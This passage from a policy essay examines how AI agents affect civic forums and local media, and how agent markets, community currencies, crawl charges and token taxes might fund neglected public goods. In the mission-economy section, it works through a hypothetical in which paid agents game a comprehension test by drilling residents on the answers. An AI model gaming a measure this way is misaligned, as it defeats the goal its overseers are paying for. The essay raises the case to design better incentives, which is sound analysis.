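*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to the order of posts in a feed, which Community Notes does not decide. The researchers recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, software in each person's browser moved posts that were hostile to the other party or to democracy either up or down the feed. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but a platform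 could apply the same change to everyone for years. The researchers reordered the feeds without X's help, so an agent advocate could offer the same service wherever platforms give it access.

However, agreement is a poor measure of importance. A notice about a budget meeting gets few reactions, and a minority with a real grievance may never win the majority's approval. Agents also make agreement easier to fake. Someone with 1,000 accounts could have half pose as supporters of one side and half as supporters of the other, then have them all approve the same advert.

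Platforms mostly decide for themselves how to rank content. Goodman notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court strongly signalled that the constitution protects platforms' choices about what to show, so a law that dictated a feed's order would probably be challenged in court. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling, but does not require them to reward agreement.

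### Banned sales and places without sellers

Bans on buying votes and kidneys already apply to people who use AI agents, because the law forbids the trade however someone arranges it. Since January 2026, defendants in California civil cases also cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Enforcement can take much longer. In 2016 Congress banned using software to get around limits on ticket purchases, but the FTC did not bring its first cases under the law until 2021. Agents' tiny payments would be even harder to catch.

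Rules can also keep an activity legal but exclude it from certain places. Vermont has banned most roadside billboards since 1968, and US states restrict campaigning near polling stations. A town could exclude commercial agents from its forum or consultations. This would protect space and attention directly, whatever the agents were optimising for.

It is hard to tell who is behind a post. Most agents do not disclose that they are AI, and strict identity checks would deter some residents. A complete ban on agents would exclude people who rely on one because they are blind or do not speak the local language. Wikipedia is more flexible. It requires bots to get approval before they edit and paid editors to disclose who pays them. A forum could similarly let agents post for named residents but confine anything for sale to a separate page.

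Such rules could conflict with a right to use agents. A small forum could keep agents out, because it has far fewer customers than the 50 million threshold in Warner's draft. It is less certain whether a town's Facebook group could do so, because the draft would require Facebook to admit agents, and the draft's access rules do not mention groups within a platform.

### Teaching agents what people value

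Most of these rules restrain agents whose scores still leave out civic and creative goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes giving AI systems, and the institutions around them, a fuller account of what people value. A system that learns only from people's choices cannot distinguish someone who clicked on a quarrel out of interest from someone who clicked out of irritation. A written instruction such as "be fair" leaves too much open to interpretation.

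The alternative is a "thick model of value". It would record what people pay attention to when they choose well, and separate lasting values from passing impulses. For example, a resident might value understanding why neighbours disagree about the school budget. An agent that knew this could show the best arguments on each side and leave out the insults, even if the resident tends to click on them.

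An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), tried one way to collect such values. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as a question from someone considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wiser in each situation. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value did not come out on top. This is good evidence that people can accept the process, but it does not show that an agent trained on the results would treat people better when money was at stake.

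Somebody still has to choose the values. The participants compared them, but the researchers chose the participants, the questions and the model that summarised the answers. A company running the same process could choose questions that suited its products. Some disagreements would also remain even if a model described them well, because residents who want lower taxes and residents who want smaller classes may understand each other and still disagree.

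But a firm that scores its agent on clicks has also chosen a value, usually without asking anyone. An explicit list would at least let people see and dispute the choice. Choosing is easier for a personal agent, which can follow its user's values, than for a forum shared by hundreds of people. The forum needs a collective decision, perhaps by a vote or a panel of residents.

No law requires developers to train agents this way, and shops may have little reason to want it. Like other commitments made under competition, richer values are most likely to last where they cost sellers little or where the forum holds every seller's agent to the same standard.

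## Can agent markets be made to fund what they neglect?

Rules can stop agents from pushing a meeting notice off the top of a page, but they don't pay anyone to write the notice. One way to pay for such work is to redesign the agents' market so that agents earn money by serving civic goals. Another is to charge or tax the existing market and spend the proceeds on that work.

### Markets by accident and by design

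Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify markets of AI agents by whether somebody planned them and by their permeability, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between the agents' market and the human economy. They expect an unplanned, highly permeable market by default. The market around x402 payments on Base fits this description. Coinbase designed the payment system but not the market that grew around it, and people can exchange the stablecoins used for payment for dollars.

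Permeability makes a market useful, but it also lets problems spread beyond it. Automated trading probably contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in US shares, and a similar crash among agents could reach people's savings. Permeability also attracts outsiders. Few operators would have set their agents to mint tokens on Moltbook if the tokens had been worthless outside the site.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest giving agents their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. They admit that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy real things for people. No single company can set the limits for the whole market, so they would require a law or an agreement among many firms.

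### Equal budgets

A separate currency would also let everyone's agent start with the same amount. This idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which people with equal budgets bid for resources. The result is fair in his sense if nobody would swap what they won, plus their unspent money, for what somebody else ended up with.

Suppose a forum auctions its top slot each week, and every resident gets 100 credits a year. A café that wants the slot all year can bid about two credits a week. A volunteer who cares only about the two weeks before the budget vote can bid 50 in each, and will almost certainly win. If bids were in dollars, the café would probably win every week.

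The advantage disappears if the volunteer can sell the credits to the café for $20, so equal budgets only work if permeability is low. The café could also open 50 accounts, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want proof that each budget belongs to a different person. They also worry that better agents would bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would have no say.

Seattle has tried something similar with people. Since 2017 the city has sent residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for local office but may not sell. *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (Griffith and Noonen, 2022) estimated that the scheme raised the number of donors by about 350%. But fewer than one in ten residents typically use their vouchers, so an equal budget does not guarantee equal influence. An agent could remind people to use their vouchers or spend them on their behalf, though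 a city might not want software to choose which candidates receive them.

### How an agent would earn from a mission

In a mission economy, participants earn by advancing a publicly chosen goal. The economist Mariana Mazzucato developed the idea for governments and firms, and Tomašev and colleagues extend it to agents. Suppose a town wants more residents to understand the school budget. A scheme along their lines could work as follows:

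1. Residents vote for the mission, and the council sets aside $10,000.
2. The council offers $10 for each resident who correctly answers five questions about the budget.
3. An agent takes on the work and hires other agents to translate the budget and find times when residents are free.
4. An independent examiner tests the residents and issues a signed digital certificate for each one who passes.
5. The council pays the first agent, which passes on a share to every agent that helped.
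6. Agents with many certificates find it easier to get work on the next mission.

Under this scheme, the agents' search for profit funds translation and explanations that no customer would have bought, even if the agents do not care about the school.

They would also have a reason to cheat. If an agent spends $4 on computing to explain the budget properly, but only 50 cents to drill a resident on the five answers, it makes $6 by explaining and $9.50 by drilling. The council could write new questions for each test. If only one in five drilled residents then passed, drilling would earn $1.50 on average, less than explaining. But the agents would still earn nothing by helping a resident who understands the budget and wants to argue against it.

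### When the mission becomes another score

Markets built for public goals have succeeded or failed depending on how directly they measured those goals. From 1995 the United States limited the total sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and let them trade permits. Schmalensee and Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) that emissions fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, while electricity from coal rose 25%. Cheaper low-sulphur coal helped, as did chimney monitors that measured the pollution itself.

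A UN carbon scheme used a worse measure. It gave chemical plants credits for the amount of climate-warming waste gas they destroyed, although the goal was to have less of it in the air. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian plants in the scheme produced far more of the gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

Most civic goals can't be measured as directly as emissions from a chimney. A council can count the people at a meeting, but if it pays agents for attendance, they may attract people who come only for a free dinner. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes broader scores that cover health, relationships and several other parts of life, with safeguards to prevent gains in one part from offsetting unacceptable losses in another. Such a limit would have stopped the feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example before it wiped out variety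 and well-being. But nobody has tested the scores in a field trial, and Ruan and colleagues do not think the scores are ready to be used as an AI system's reward.

Somebody also has to choose the mission. Tomašev and colleagues cite five criticisms of mission-based policy, including that it relies too much on top-down government, consults too few kinds of people and picks winners in advance. All three problems could arise in the budget example. The council wrote the budget, so it might favour questions about how many classrooms it will repair over questions about which teachers it will dismiss. Tomašev and colleagues want missions to come from consensus and democratic processes, but those processes need the healthy public debate that a civic mission is meant to support.

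Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small trials, such as having agents run a campus energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. These are sensible first trials because meters and delivery records can show whether the agents did the job. But none of these tasks is a civic or creative goal, and they accept that markets capture some human needs poorly.

Paying for a civic goal therefore protects it only as far as the town can measure what it wants. Where it can't, a fixed fee is safer, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder example. The town could pay a librarian a salary to hold budget sessions and let residents decide each year whether to continue. But even a salary might discourage neighbours who used to explain the budget for free.

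### Community currencies

A community can also pay for favours in a currency that only its members use. In a time bank, for example, an hour spent driving a neighbour to hospital earns an hour of somebody else's help. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which such currencies increased participation and created new links between members. They also cite a finding that non-commercial exchanges may help local trade grow, and that this trade keeps the currency circulating. But people who join a time bank are probably more sociable than average, so studies of members can exaggerate the benefits.

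A trial in Kenya provides stronger evidence, at least about trade. In *Community Currencies as Crisis Response* (2021), Mqamelo compared people who received about $30 in a digital community currency with a control group. Recipients traded more in the currency and spent more of it on food and water. Some of this may have replaced spending in Kenyan shillings. The trial was also mainly about economic relief rather than civic life.

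Many schemes do not last. In *Community Currency in the United States* (2005), the sociologist Ed Collom found that only about a fifth of the 82 systems started since 1991 were still active. One common problem is that more people want help than offer it. Another is that credits have to stay local to serve local goals, but a member can't pay rent with them.

AI agents could take over the bookkeeping and match members with each other, which might keep more schemes alive. But the agents should not earn credits themselves. An hour is a useful unit because each person has only 24 a day, and an agent could claim 10,000 hours of tutoring overnight and make everyone else's credits worthless.

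Communities could also use ordinary money to support posts they value. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a social network where communities pay subscriptions to raise the ranking of posts that unite their members or represent their disagreements fairly. Creators would earn money or prominence for such posts, and the network would subsidise new and poorly served communities until they could pay. On a town forum, a parents' group and a taxpayers' association might both support a clear summary of the budget dispute. The network has not been built. Without generous subsidies, a wealthy golf club could buy more prominence than a tenants' group.

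### Charging AI companies for what they read

The simplest way to fund content that agents use is to charge for it. Cloudflare is well placed to collect the money because it handles traffic for many websites and can block crawlers that don't pay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that the company planned to block AI training bots from pages with adverts by default from 15 September 2026.

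How much a publisher earns depends on whether AI companies pay per page fetched or per answer. The local news site earned 1.5 cents in advertising from each visit, so it would lose $450 a month if agents replaced 30,000 of its visits from Google. Suppose an AI company fetches one of the site's stories once and uses it in 30,000 answers. The site would get 1.5 cents if the company paid that amount per fetch, but would recover the full $450 if it paid that amount per answer.

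Cloudflare offers both types of charge, Pay Per Crawl and Pay Per Use. Under Pay Per Use, AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publishers, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026). Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, notes that payment covers the uses that buyers report. Buyers pay less if they report fewer uses, so publishers will need some way to check the reports.

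Lohe (2026), in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, describes a third product that would let website owners charge for any page, dataset or tool and collect the money in stablecoins through x402. The product was still in a closed trial in October. Sites may also charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. A town could use such discounts to let residents' agents read meeting notices for free while charging companies that collect the same pages in bulk. Google is running a payment pilot and Microsoft is running a marketplace. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, finds that the schemes differ in how they pay, what they report and how much control they give owners.

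These charges raise little money for small contributors. If agents use a volunteer's guide to the school budget 200 times a year, a charge of 1.5 cents per use brings in $3. The largest publishers can negotiate instead. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years.

Collective licensing gives smaller creators some of the same bargaining power. A society sells one licence for all its members' work and divides the money between them. The American music society ASCAP collected about $1.8 billion this way in 2024 and had roughly $1.7 billion to distribute. Societies usually divide money by use, so hit songs earn most of it. Wagman suggests that agents could read the price and conditions attached to each work, pay automatically and have the money split among its rights holders. This would make small payments cheaper to process, though creators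 would still receive small sums.

A flat payment treats little-known writers better. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 titles, however few people had read it. But the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so bloggers and writers whose books were unregistered got nothing for that work. Another option is to cap payments, as Britain's Public Lending Right does. It pays authors a few pence of public money per library loan, up to £6,600 a year each, which leaves more for authors whose books people seldom borrow.

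Wikipedia's articles are free for anyone to reuse, so it cannot rely on licence fees. The Wikimedia Foundation instead sells large companies faster and more reliable access to the articles through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The service brought in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, less than 2% of the Foundation's income. The total is probably higher now that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are customers. None of the money goes directly to the editors, many of whom might object if it did, but it helps pay for the servers and staff they depend on.

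### How a token tax would work

Licence fees go to people who own content, so they don't fund things nobody owns, such as an informed vote or a well-attended meeting. A tax could raise money for both. A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models, where tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, not the digital coins that agents minted on Moltbook. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a tax set as a percentage of the tokens' price, so a 10% tax would add 10 cents to $1 of tokens. The government of the country where the customer lives would collect it.

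Three members of the US House of Representatives proposed a version of this in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. A company with tokens worth $600 million and AI revenue of $1 billion would pay $30 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than the $12 million it would owe on its tokens. Greg Casar, the bill's main sponsor, said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that the revenue measure stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

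Companies could still try to avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues point out that only the developer sees everything a model generates, including hidden reasoning, so the developer can report too few tokens. They want cloud companies to check the figures, with standard charges or full inspections where checks fail, but they describe reliable outside checks and standard charges as unsolved problems. Firms can also run free models on their own computers. Under the House bill, these firms would owe the tax if they used the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), but that would be hard to prove if a firm had simply stopped hiring.

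Sellers will also pass some of the tax on to customers. If an AI company raises its prices to cover 70% of a 10% tax, a charity that uses $100 of AI a month to translate council papers pays $7 more. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. They add that the tax's two aims, discouraging AI use and raising revenue, conflict, since a tax high enough to discourage use leaves less use to tax.

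Taxes can also build up when agents hire other agents. Suppose three agents each do $1 of work, the second hires the first, and the third hires the second. If each adds a 10% tax to its full price, including what it paid the previous agent, the first charges $1.10, the second $2.31 and the third $3.64. The customer pays 64 cents in tax on $3 of work, compared with 30 cents if one company does everything. The Cato Institute (2026) makes this objection to taxes on computing power, which also raise costs at an early stage of production.

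Irwin and colleagues would avoid this build-up by taxing only final use, with an exemption for smaller AI companies. Brookings' *Future tax policy* similarly distinguishes final services from productive investment. This is good economics but awkward for a forum, because a resident who asks an assistant to explain the budget pays the tax as a final user, while the café's posting agent is presumably exempt as a business expense.

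### Other taxes and where the money would go

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists alternatives, including a tax on surveillance-based advertising, which would make capturing people's attention less profitable. Maryland has taxed large companies' digital advertising since 2022 to help fund schools, though the companies have challenged the tax in court. Electricity is easier to measure than tokens or adverts, and *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes a bill that would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. Its sponsor expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.

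These taxes help a neglected goal only if someone spends the money on it. The House token tax would fund work in housing, infrastructure, child and elder care, education, health and scientific research. Leddy does not list local news or the arts among its purposes. Cities and nonprofits could apply for grants. The bill went to two House committees when it was introduced (*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026) and faces the same January deadline as Senator Warner's bill.

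Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies through a public fund. According to the bill's text, published by his office, OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested public funds themselves. Shares would give people an income from AI even if they lost their wages, a loss that worries Kulveit and colleagues. They would also give the public a financial interest in OpenAI selling more adverts in ChatGPT.

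### Public money for AI and for commons

Governments can fund shared resources without a new tax. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has spent public money on maintaining open-source software since 2022. One of its first projects was curl, whose maintainer has had to deal with many false security reports written by AI. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open AI model trained on a public supercomputer. A public assistant built on such a model would not need advertising income, but it would have to be good enough for people to choose it over ChatGPT.

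Officials normally decide who gets public grants, which is risky for a newspaper that reports on those officials. Quadratic funding leaves more of the choice to small donors. A project's total is

*(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

where each *c* is one person's donation and a public fund pays whatever the donors did not. If 25 residents each give $4 to a local news site, the total is (25 × 2)², or $2,500, and the fund pays $2,400. If a shop gives $100 to its own newsletter, the total is $100, and the fund pays nothing. The platform Gitcoin has used versions of this formula since 2019 to distribute tens of millions of dollars, much of it to open-source software. As with equal budgets, the fund has to check identities, because the shop could get the full $2,400 by splitting its $100 among 25 fake donors.

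| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses what to fund | Do small contributors benefit? | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission economy of agents | Government or another sponsor | Whoever sets the mission | If they can take on small tasks | On paper only |
| Community currency | Members, with time or goods | Members, one exchange at a time | Yes, within the group | Yes, among people |
| Prosocial media | Subscribers and advertisers | Communities | With subsidies | On paper only |
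| Charges per crawl or use | AI companies | AI systems, through what they read | Very little | In trials |
| Collective licence | Companies that use the work | The society's formula | More with flat payments or caps | Yes, in music |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Large companies | Wikimedia Foundation | Indirectly | Yes |
| Token tax | AI companies and their customers | Lawmakers | Through grants | Bill in Congress |
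| Quadratic funding | Donors and a matching fund | Donors | Yes, if many people give | Yes |

A government could combine the schemes that raise the most money with those that give small contributors the most say. The proposed electricity tax would raise about $5 a year for each American, or roughly $41,000 for a town of 8,000 people. That would cover the $12,000 a year for moderating the forum and leave enough for a part-time reporter. If each resident received the $5 as a voucher for local news, arts or shared software, no official would have to choose which projects to fund. Agents would then compete for the vouchers, and the town would need to check whether they did so by reporting on the council or by frightening people about it.
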